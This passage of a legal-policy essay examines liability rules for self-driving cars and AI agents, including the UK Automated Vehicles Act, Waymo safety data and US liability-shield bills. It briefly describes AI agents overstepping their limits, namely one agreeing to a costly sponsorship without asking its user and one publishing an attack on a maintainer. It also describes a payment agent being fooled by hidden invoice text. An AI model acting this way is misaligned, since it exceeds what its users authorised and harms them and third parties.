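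SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive anywhere a person could). At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human backup under set conditions.

### The self-driving test

A car passes the British test if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and nobody is watching the road, ready to step in. A Level 2 system therefore can't pass, however well it drives. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. These terms are loose, so the government must write a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim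 for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer British roads overall.

A car passes the test only for particular places and conditions. A carmaker might get approval for a feature that drives on motorways in dry weather, but the same feature could fail the test for city streets. Some features need a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who isn't driving but could take control. A driverless taxi has no such person, so the government can require a licensed operator to deal with problems on its journeys.

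Every authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for keeping the car up to the test's standard. The company must be competent, of good repute and of good financial standing, and it is listed in a public register. Regulations still have to set how much money good financial standing requires, but an electronic person with a $5 million fund, or a subsidiary set up to have no assets, shouldn't qualify.

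### What the person in the car still answers for

Suppose a woman is reading a novel while her authorised car drives itself along the motorway and breaks the speed limit. Under Part 2 of the Act, she commits no offence, because a user-in-charge isn't criminally liable for the way the car drives. She would still commit an offence if she were drunk, since the immunity doesn't cover her condition. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a car she tampered with to make it drive itself where it shouldn't.

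Before the car leaves its approved conditions, it may issue a "transition demand" for her to take over. The government must make rules to ensure that she can notice the demand and has enough time to respond, and that the car keeps driving safely in the meantime. Once that time runs out, her immunity generally ends. But if she has fainted, the car must still deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping. If it fails to do so and an offence results, she remains immune.

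This division is sensible because someone who has been reading a novel can't judge a junction the instant she looks up, and the company that invited her to look away is better able to design the handover.

### Duties that continue after the pass

The government must monitor how authorised cars perform and publish a report every year. It can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the car no longer satisfies the test, if somebody breaches a condition, or if the car commits even one traffic infraction. A car commits an infraction if a person in control would have committed an offence by doing the same thing, assuming nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind.

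The government can also order the company to fix a problem, compensate road users, or pay a penalty that may depend on its turnover. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding information it requires, is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of incident and somebody then dies or is seriously injured in one. Managers can be guilty as well as the company. A company that fitted its cars with software to recognize the driving test, as Volkswagen did with emissions tests, would therefore risk prison sentences for its managers as well as a fine.

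American regulators have already needed some of these powers. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. The suspension would have helped the pedestrian much less if the permits had also barred her from suing.

### The insurer pays first

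Under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays for injuries and most property damage. Victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then claim from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that injured road users will rely mainly on these insurers, along with any compensation the government orders under the newer Act.

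Suppose a software fault makes a self-driving car hit a motorcyclist, who loses £300,000. The motorcyclist can collect from the car's insurer without hiring a software expert. If the same fault causes 40 such accidents, the insurer has paid £12 million and can easily justify paying £200,000 for an expert investigation, which the bakery couldn't afford.

| | A person is driving | An authorised car is driving itself |
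|---|---|---|
| Who answers for speeding? | The driver | The self-driving entity, through regulatory sanctions |
| Whom does an injured motorcyclist claim from? | The driver, whose insurer pays | The car's insurer |
| Must the motorcyclist prove carelessness? | Yes | No |
| Who may bear the cost in the end? | The driver's insurer | The car's insurer, or the manufacturer if the insurer proves a claim |

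The scheme leaves part of the cost of accidents with insurers and car owners. When an insurer can't prove that the manufacturer was liable, it bears the loss and car owners pay for it in their premiums. An unsafe model would become more expensive to insure, which would hurt its sales. That gives the manufacturer a weaker incentive than strict liability would, but the victim is paid either way.

### A test that no car has taken

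The government can't authorise any car until the safety principles take effect. It published a draft on 17 June 2026 and consulted on it until September. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament to expect the final version in 2027. In 2025 the Department for Transport expected the full Act to operate from the second half of 2027. So nobody yet knows how the test will work in practice.

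One part of the Act, the permit scheme for automated passenger services, has applied since 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*). But London's first robotaxis, which Wayve supplies to Uber, operate as ordinary private hire cars, so they legally need a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

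The ten draft principles in *Automated vehicles* (2026) describe behavior rather than results. For example, cars should anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and respond to the emergency services. The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Human collision rates also vary by road, and some police data are unreliable. Finally, collisions happen after authorisation, so counting them can't help an official decide whether to authorise a car.

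The draft also addresses two weaknesses of averages. It says that cars should not disproportionately increase the danger to any group of road users, and that any comparison with human drivers should use sober, attentive, law-abiding British drivers in similar places and conditions.

How safe an automated car looks next to human drivers depends heavily on the country. Koopman and Widen give one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the UK. A car with half the American death rate would kill one person every 148 million miles, which is still worse than the UK average. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) was right to doubt that safety claims from American cities would necessarily hold on London's roads.

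Some respondents to the government's consultation thought "careful and competent" was too low a standard for a machine that never gets tired. Others, mostly from the industry, replied that nobody had defined a higher one. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft. Behavioral tests for cars have the same weaknesses as the clerks' exam, but in Britain, if a test mistakenly lets an unsafe car onto the road, its victims can still be compensated.

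### The computer driver

The negligence rule that Koopman and Widen prefer also compares machines with careful humans, but only after an accident. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they ask legislatures to enact the rule by creating a legal category called the "computer driver". Victims could sue the manufacturer for the computer driver's negligence, but the computer would not become a legal person or owe damages itself.

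Koopman and Widen (2023) state the standard more exactly in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*. The computer driver is negligent whenever it fails to "imitate or exceed" the care of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances. If a driverless taxi turns across the path of a cyclist at dusk, the jury asks whether an attentive driver would have seen the cyclist and waited. The jury can answer without an explanation of the software, and the taxi's safety record over its previous million miles doesn't affect the answer.

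The Turing test also requires a machine to imitate a human, but any convincing imitation passes. GPT-4.5 passed by resembling a teenager who wasn't trying very hard. A computer driver that imitated typical motorists would sometimes speed or follow too closely, which is why Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, insists on a "reasonable driver" instead of an average one. A developer also takes a Turing test only once, with a version it chooses, whereas after each crash a jury judges the version that was driving, in the situation that hurt someone, and earlier passes don't count.

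A victim's own carelessness, such as cycling without lights, could still reduce the award, which is fair to the manufacturer because people do careless things around robots.

Liability is harder to assign when a human and the car share the driving. Koopman warns against turning the human into a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a machine's failure. He and Widen would set a period after the car hands over control during which the human can't legally be at fault. If the law set it at ten seconds and the car crashed four seconds after the handover, the manufacturer couldn't blame the driver for reacting too slowly. Ten seconds may be too short on an icy mountain road, so a court should still be able to excuse a driver who needed longer.

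The proposal also fits the American division of power, in which the federal government regulates vehicles and states regulate drivers. If the law treated driving software only as equipment, states could lose much of their authority over how cars behave on their roads.

### When the law calls software the driver

Several American laws already name a driver or operator for self-driving cars, but for different purposes. In 2016 the federal road safety regulator told Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" when interpreting some vehicle standards. This helped settle technical questions, such as what the standards required of a car with no human driver, but it didn't decide who would pay for a crash.

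Florida's 2019 law makes an engaged automated driving system the "operator" under the state's traffic code, even if a person is in the car. That relieves the passenger of a driver's duties, but a victim still has to identify a company and a legal ground for suing it. A 2017 Texas law avoided part of this problem by naming the owner of the driving system as the operator, but only for assessing compliance with traffic law.

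Michigan's law is the most useful of these to victims. It treats the system as the driver for traffic purposes and requires manufacturers that run certain on-demand fleets to assume liability for each incident in which their system is at fault. Since July 2026, police in California have also been able to send a manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when they see its driverless car break a traffic law.

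Whether a statute calls the software the "driver" therefore matters much less than what it says about liability. A legislature could call the software the driver and make the manufacturer liable for its driving, which is roughly what Widen and Koopman want. Or it could call the software the driver without assigning liability, and leave victims to argue about the rest.

In Germany, a victim's compensation hardly depends on whether the car is labeled self-driving. The keeper of a car, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injuries it causes, whether a person or the software was driving, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. The keeper's insurer can then claim against the manufacturer. A 2021 law allows Level 4 vehicles in approved areas if a human technical supervisor, who may work remotely, can shut them down. German law limits the keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries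 to €5 million per accident, or €10 million when the use of an automated driving function caused the harm, so a more capable car comes with more liability, as in Britain.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the best safety record that any company could currently offer in support of a liability threshold. In 2025, its researchers published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that compared 56.7 million miles without a human driver to human driving in the same areas. In that study, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists.

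*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury. The larger study also divided crashes into eleven types, and the biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles driven in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

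| Waymo compared with | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Human drivers of new cars with modern safety equipment | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Judging by the second row, Koopman and Widen's worry about a risk subsidy largely does not apply to Waymo. If automatic emergency braking explained most of Waymo's advantage, the advantage would have shrunk much more against new cars that also have it.

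With these results, Waymo would easily pass Abbott's threshold, but they also suggest that it doesn't need the lighter standard. Under existing American law, Waymo generated 8 bodily injury claims where human drivers would have generated 100. Even if each claim against a rich company cost five times as much, the total would be only 40 percent of the total for human drivers. Strict liability would add some claims, but it would have to add a great many to make the robot more expensive to insure than a person.

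The evidence is limited because Waymo supplied the data for the insurance study and wrote the crash study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides some outside support by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage figures. Suppose a company's cars had 20 crashes, 2 of them at intersections, where human drivers would have had 100, 30 of them at intersections. The share of crashes at intersections would be 10 percent instead of 30, and an outsider could see that difference in public crash reports. The mix is consistent with the improvements Waymo reported, but it can't show how often the cars crash.

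The studies also can't establish a death rate. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, fewer than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even if the fleet had no deaths. Good results on ordinary days provide little evidence about failures that a whole fleet shares. Koopman and Widen mention a power cut that disables a city's traffic lights, which could disrupt hundreds of cars in the same hour.

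### A crash below the threshold

The most important American verdict so far concerns a car that was not meant to drive itself. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

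McGee admitted fault for being distracted and settled separately with both families. Tesla argued that its technology had nothing to do with the crash, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company 33 percent responsible, according to Parameter. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums total $42.6 million, a third of the roughly $129 million in losses, and McGee's share accounts for the rest.

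The jury decided that Tesla's design and release of Autopilot had helped drivers stop paying attention. The plaintiffs' lawyers also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled people (Fortune, 2025). Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected its request to overturn the verdict, and Tesla was expected to appeal.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so it would automatically fail Britain's self-driving test. Under any scheme that changes responsibility at a fixed point, even one that protects victims, a carmaker can stay just below that point, sell a system that does nearly all the driving, and leave the customer responsible for the crashes. The British Act partly addresses this by making it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself. The jury in *Benavides* could address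 it more directly, by looking at what each side had done and dividing the blame.

Abbott cited a lower death rate for Autopilot than for human drivers. Even if the comparison had been fair, the jury couldn't have determined from it whether Tesla should have done more to keep McGee's eyes on the road. Under a rule like Diamantis's, a good enough average safety record could have ended the case before anyone considered that question.

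### From cars to general-purpose AI

Britain has built a capability test for automated vehicles that seems workable, which supports the case for such tests. But it would be hard to copy for a general-purpose model, because driving has several features that most of the model's work lacks.

An authorised car has fixed operating conditions, but a general-purpose model might draft a will, recommend a drug dose and pay an invoice, and no official could list the circumstances in which it is safe. An agent with one job is a better candidate for authorisation. A regulator could authorise the invoice agent to pay existing suppliers at known accounts, up to $5,000 at a time. The bakery's $40,000 payment to a new account would then have been outside the limits and needed a human's approval.

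Driving also has written rules, so anyone can check whether a car broke one, for example by running a red light. The British scheme relies on this when it treats a single infraction as a reason to act. Payment agents have no comparable rules, such as a requirement to call a supplier about new account details, though a trade body could write them fairly quickly. Writing rules for a chatbot that discusses whatever a lonely teenager brings up would be much harder.

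The missing accident baseline is probably the hardest to supply. Police and insurers have counted crashes for decades, but nobody counts how many invoices human clerks misdirect, let alone how often friends give bad advice, and its victims may never realize what caused their loss.

Widen and Koopman's standard is easier to apply outside driving because it doesn't need a baseline. Even without fraud statistics, a jury can decide whether a careful clerk would have made that telephone call. The standard works less well when no human does the job, as with an agent that negotiates with 3,000 suppliers overnight. A jury would then have to compare the agent with another machine or fall back on product liability.

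Compulsory insurance would also need changes. The 2018 Act covers injury and property damage, so a copy of it would leave the bakery unpaid unless lawmakers added financial losses. Insurers would find the risk harder to price because a general-purpose model can enter new conditions whenever it gets a new customer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* examines how to charge for a driverless fleet that moves into new operating conditions, which is difficult even with data from 170.7 million miles of Waymo's driving.

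The authorised self-driving entity is the easiest part to copy, because the role isn't specific to driving. A payment agent may combine one company's model, another company's software and a bank's settings, and each of the three can blame the other two. A legislature could bar the agent from handling money until one solvent company had accepted responsibility for the agent in a public register. The bakery's lawyer could then look up the defendant in a few minutes.

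## Liability shields based on safety reports and certification

Several American bills would let a developer limit its liability before anything goes wrong, whereas a register of responsible companies would make developers easier to sue. Most of the bills require documents or audits rather than a passed capability test. A developer could qualify for protection under some of them even if it published a bad test result.

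These bills set no pass mark, so nobody needs to train an agent to reach one. That avoids one problem with the clerks' exam, but the bills share its main drawback for victims, because something the developer did before the harm can decide whether the victim has a claim.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have freed developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harm". The bill defines this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also come about in one of two ways:

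- The model helps someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a human did it.

The shield applies only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and has published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The protocol describes how the developer tests for critical harms, which results would concern it, and which safeguards it uses. The developer must follow the protocol until it releases the model. The report summarizes the test results and what the developer did about any risks it found.

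The developer writes the protocol, so it chooses the tests and decides what happens after a bad result. The bill requires only an illustrative summary of the actions the developer "may take". Even if a model crossed the developer's own danger threshold, the developer could release it and keep the shield, as long as the protocol allowed the release and no court found it reckless.

A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, by agreeing to let a US federal agency evaluate its models and publish information about the released ones, or by complying with another state's similar law. None of these routes depends on a good evaluation. A developer could also skip the documents for a new model if it expected no material difference from one it had already evaluated. This exception is generous because neighboring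 versions can behave very differently.

The shield would also produce a strange result at its lower limit. Suppose a developer is careless but not reckless, and its model commits a crime on its own that kills 99 people. At $10 million per death, the developer could owe $990 million, but if one more person died, it would owe nothing. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm has a similar cutoff with the opposite effect.

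OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer also testified against inconsistent state rules. That is a fair complaint, but states could adopt identical safety rules without shielding anyone from lawsuits.

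*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness sets a very low bar for developers. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little.

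Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) reprints a claim by Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor describes the question, it didn't mention the bill's conditions for the exemption, so the poll is weak evidence about this bill.

In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports her explanation that OpenAI had been silent on that provision and some people took this as an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to accept because the shield was the bill's central provision and its sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments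 Committee on 22 May, after several extended deadlines.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a different bill, SB 315, which requires the largest developers to follow a published safety framework and hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July (WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026)). A Senate amendment to the bill (Illinois General Assembly) expressly preserves existing duties and remedies. The amendment gives victims no new right to sue, but a developer that complied would still face ordinary lawsuits.

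### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the federal RISE Act (*S. 2081*) in June 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would protect developers from liability for errors their AI makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. The bill sets no minimum number of victims, so it would affect many more ordinary cases than SB 3444.

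Before deployment, the developer would have to publish a model card, a technical document that covers the training data, test methods, performance, intended uses and limitations. It would also have to publish the model specification, which sets out how the model should behave, and give professionals clear warnings about known failures. The developer could redact trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and it would have to justify each redaction in writing. Recklessness, willful misconduct and fraud would remain grounds for a lawsuit.

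The idea behind the bill is sensible. A radiologist who has been warned that a tool often misses small tumors can check for them herself. She also has professional duties and usually malpractice insurance. If she ignores the warning, she is the right person to sue.

A liability shield can leave injured people with no one to sue when the professional was careful too. In Selbst's example of the diagnostic tool, 98 women had no claim against doctors who had reasonably relied on it. Under the RISE Act, those women couldn't sue the developer for a careless design either if it had published honest documents. The developer might even have disclosed in the model card that the tool barely helps women. That disclosure would help the doctor, but it wouldn't compensate a patient who never read it.

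The shield wouldn't apply if the bakery used the invoice agent itself, because a baker isn't a learned professional. But if the bakery's accountant ran the agent on its behalf, and accountants counted as learned professionals, the bakery could lose its claim against the developer. It would then have to prove that the accountant was careless.

### California's certification bill

California's SB 813 relied on outside certifiers instead of the developer's own documents. In its March 2025 version, private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" would certify AI models and applications, and certified developers would receive immunity from civil claims, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury describes the protection as an affirmative defense, which the developer would have to raise in court. Certification was voluntary, and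 the certifier could revoke it, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author.

By May 2025, legislators had replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care (California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025)). This is much weaker protection than immunity, because evidence can overcome the presumption and the victim in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. The presumption could still sway a jury, and it would matter when a court might otherwise infer carelessness from the accident itself.

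Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further revised version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the law sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, the new name for the certifiers. The article mentions no protection from lawsuits. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own standards before national and international ones were ready. Transformer reports that Connecticut's legislature has also passed a voluntary pilot program for verification organizations.

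### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a federal version, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. It would require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed verification organization to judge whether the framework was good enough.

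That second judgment is more demanding than a compliance audit, since a company can follow a bad plan. The certifier must assess whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The certifier would report at least every six months, but a favorable report wouldn't protect the developer from lawsuits.

The bill does shield the certifiers. If a model they assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A certifier that carelessly overlooked a risk would owe nothing. This shield is defensible while the developer remains liable, because few organizations would assess frontier models if one mistake could cost them $1 billion. It would be much worse combined with the original SB 813's shield for developers, because then neither the developer nor the certifier would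 pay.

| Measure | What the developer must do | Effect on victims' claims |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 (stalled) | Publish a protocol and report, and follow the protocol until release | No claim for critical harm without intent or recklessness |
| RISE Act (introduced) | Publish and update a model card, a specification and warnings | No claim over professional use without recklessness or worse |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Get certified | Developer immune |
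| SB 813, May 2025 version | Get certified | Court presumes reasonable care unless the victim rebuts it |
| SB 315 (Senate amendment) | Follow a safety framework and undergo audits | Existing claims preserved |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Follow a safety framework and undergo audits; the largest also need a certifier's assessment | No shield for developers; certifiers largely immune |

### The case for a shield

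The most thoughtful defense of certification comes from Fathom, which has a stake in the idea because it sponsored SB 813. Fathom argues that under negligence law, judges and juries who aren't experts decide what counts as reasonable care, and only after somebody is hurt. A juror might have to decide whether a company chose the right safety tests ten years earlier. By then the field would have changed so much that developers would learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Fathom prefers standards that experts update constantly and that companies can meet in advance at a reasonable cost.

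The argument that developers need a clear standard has considerable merit. The settlement in *Garcia*, for example, left other chatbot developers without a ruling on what reasonable care required. A developer that can't predict what a jury will demand may spend money on lawyers instead of safeguards, or keep a useful product off the market. If a clear standard requires a screen for hidden text, the developer can install one and continue its work.

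But the argument doesn't support SB 3444 or the RISE Act, because neither bill gives developers an expert standard of care. Courts would still have to decide, years later, whether the developer had been reckless. Under SB 3444, they might also have to decide whether it had followed its own protocol. Certification does supply a standard, so the early version of SB 813 had a much better claim to solve the problem Fathom describes.

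Even then, a court can use an expert standard without treating it as conclusive. Suppose the certifier requires a filter for white text, which costs the payment agent's developer $50,000 a year and prevents $150,000 of fraud. The full screen costs $200,000 and prevents $400,000, so going beyond the standard would cost another $150,000 and prevent another $250,000 of fraud. A developer with immunity has no legal reason to spend the extra money. If certification is only evidence of care, the developer could still lose a lawsuit for omitting a precaution that was clearly worth the cost.

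Fathom itself wants plaintiffs to keep "their day in court" and courts to be able to redefine the law. A presumption like the one in the May 2025 bill serves those aims better than immunity does.

### Tugboats, catheters and drug labels

American courts already ordinarily treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care. In March 1928, two tugboats, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, so these owners had followed industry custom. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful precaution.

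Courts generally treat compliance with safety regulations the same way. It helps the defendant but doesn't settle the case, because a regulation may set only a minimum, though breaking one is strong evidence of negligence. A developer could show the jury its certificate, and the bakery could reply that the certifier never considered hidden text. The RISE Act would move away from this rule by judging whether a model card was as rigorous as those of "industry peers", which is close to the standard the tug owners argued for and lost.

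Medical device law is the best precedent for a shield. In 1996, a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond the pressure its label allowed. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the device premarket approval, its most demanding review. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this approval barred the Riegels' claims about the catheter's design and labeling. Federal law forbids states to add their own requirements for such devices, and the Court treated a jury's verdict as a state requirement.

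Premarket approval requires far more than the AI bills do. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, and makers needed its permission to change an approved design in ways that affected safety. Patients could still sue a maker that had violated the FDA's requirements. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had already held that a much lighter review, which averaged 20 hours, did not bar design claims. Under SB 3444, a developer could get its shield even if no official had read its protocol.

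FDA approval of a drug's label didn't have the same effect. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected the nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method. The FDA had approved the label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that she could still sue over its inadequate warning. Congress hadn't barred such claims for drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. The Court also noted that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA does, especially as new risks emerge after sale.

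An AI developer is in much the same position as the drug company in *Wyeth*, because it can usually change its model or warnings at will and sees problems first. *Wyeth* is therefore the better guide for AI, at least until a regulator examines each version of a model as closely as the FDA examined the catheter.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. A developer might also cite *Riegel* here, to argue that a verdict against it for inadequate testing imposes a new obligation of this kind. The argument should fail, because the bill preserves generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, including negligence and product liability law. But Congress could avoid years of litigation by copying the sentence in the Illinois amendment that preserves existing remedies.

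### Competition among certifiers

Certifiers also need customers, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Suppose one certifier requires the $200,000 screen, another accepts the $50,000 filter, and both certificates give the same immunity. A developer saves $150,000 a year by choosing the lenient certifier, and the strict one loses business. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* notes that SB 813's certifiers had to be financially independent, but urges caution about who does the certifying.

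There is good evidence from outside AI that auditors underreport violations by the companies that hire them. In 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues published an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent checks found that 59 percent did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they inspected polluted less.

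The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this approach. Certifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's audit office would report on their independence every year. A certifier would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The risk of losing its license partly makes up for a certifier's immunity from lawsuits.

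But the largest developers would still choose their own certifiers, and there are very few such developers. A certifier with three clients could lose a third of its income by angering one. The Under Secretary of Commerce who issues the licenses should probably also assign the certifiers and collect their fees from developers through a common fund.

Ordinary liability would also give developers a reason to pay for a strict certifier. A certificate would only be evidence, and a jury could give it more weight if it came from a strict certifier than from one that has never failed a client. If every certificate brings the same immunity, developers do best to buy the cheapest one.

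### Risks that appear after certification

A certifier might approve the payment agent in January, before anyone has thought of hiding instructions in tiny gray text. By March, the developer knows about the trick. The wording of the liability shield determines whether the January certificate still protects the developer.

SB 3444 handles post-release monitoring badly. The protocol has to describe how the developer will monitor deployed models and respond to new risks, but the shield requires the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release". A developer that ignored its monitoring plan for two years after release could keep the shield unless it acted recklessly.

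The RISE Act gives developers 30 days to update their documents after they release a new version or discover a new and material failure. A developer that misses the deadline loses its immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. If doctors used a dosing tool 100,000 times a day, and a newly discovered error injured one patient in every 100,000 uses, about 30 patients would be injured before the deadline. The developer would be immune from all their claims unless it had been reckless. It could also keep its immunity by updating the model card, even if it never fixed the error.

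The FRONTIER Act requires a quicker response. A certifier that concludes its earlier approval is no longer valid has seven days to report this to the government and the developer, and the developer then has seven days to say what it will do. If the danger is imminent, the certifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. These deadlines start when the certifier reaches its conclusion, so they don't apply to risks it hasn't noticed.

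Because the FRONTIER Act leaves developers open to lawsuits, victims would keep their claims even if the certifier were slow. The developer could still show a jury its January approval, and the bakery's lawyer could ask what the developer had learned by March and why it hadn't acted.

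## Criteria for deciding who should answer

What the developer had learned by March matters because knowing about a risk is one reason to hold a company liable for the resulting harm. Other reasons are that the company controlled the system, could have prevented the harm cheaply, can afford to pay, or benefited from the activity. None of these reasons depends on how well the agent did on a capability test.

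### Choosing among developer, deployer and user

A developer controls an agent's design, while a deployer usually controls its job, permissions and spending limit. CyberScoop quotes an OpenAI report which found that models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A company that runs the same model in a different setup could therefore create most of the danger itself.

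Agents also take steps that nobody chose for them. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would search the log for the point where the agent departed from the task its user had authorized. Heyneman had approved the goal, but the agent never asked him about the sponsorship, which is a good reason not to make him pay the whole bill. Similarly, the bakery authorized payments to its flour supplier, not to a stranger.

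A user who lets an agent act with little supervision has a weaker case for avoiding responsibility. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected. According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly let it write blog posts with minimal instructions and hadn't reviewed the post about the maintainer.

Knowledge has to include what a company should have known, because otherwise a developer could strengthen its defense by not looking for risks. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. The payment agent's developer can predict that some forged invoice will fool its agent, even though it can't predict which one.

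The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Suppose that each year hidden text costs the agent's customers $400,000, and they make 30,000 payments to new accounts. Each call to a supplier would cost a customer $4 in time, or the bank $10.

| Precaution | Annual cost | Fraud prevented | Net saving |
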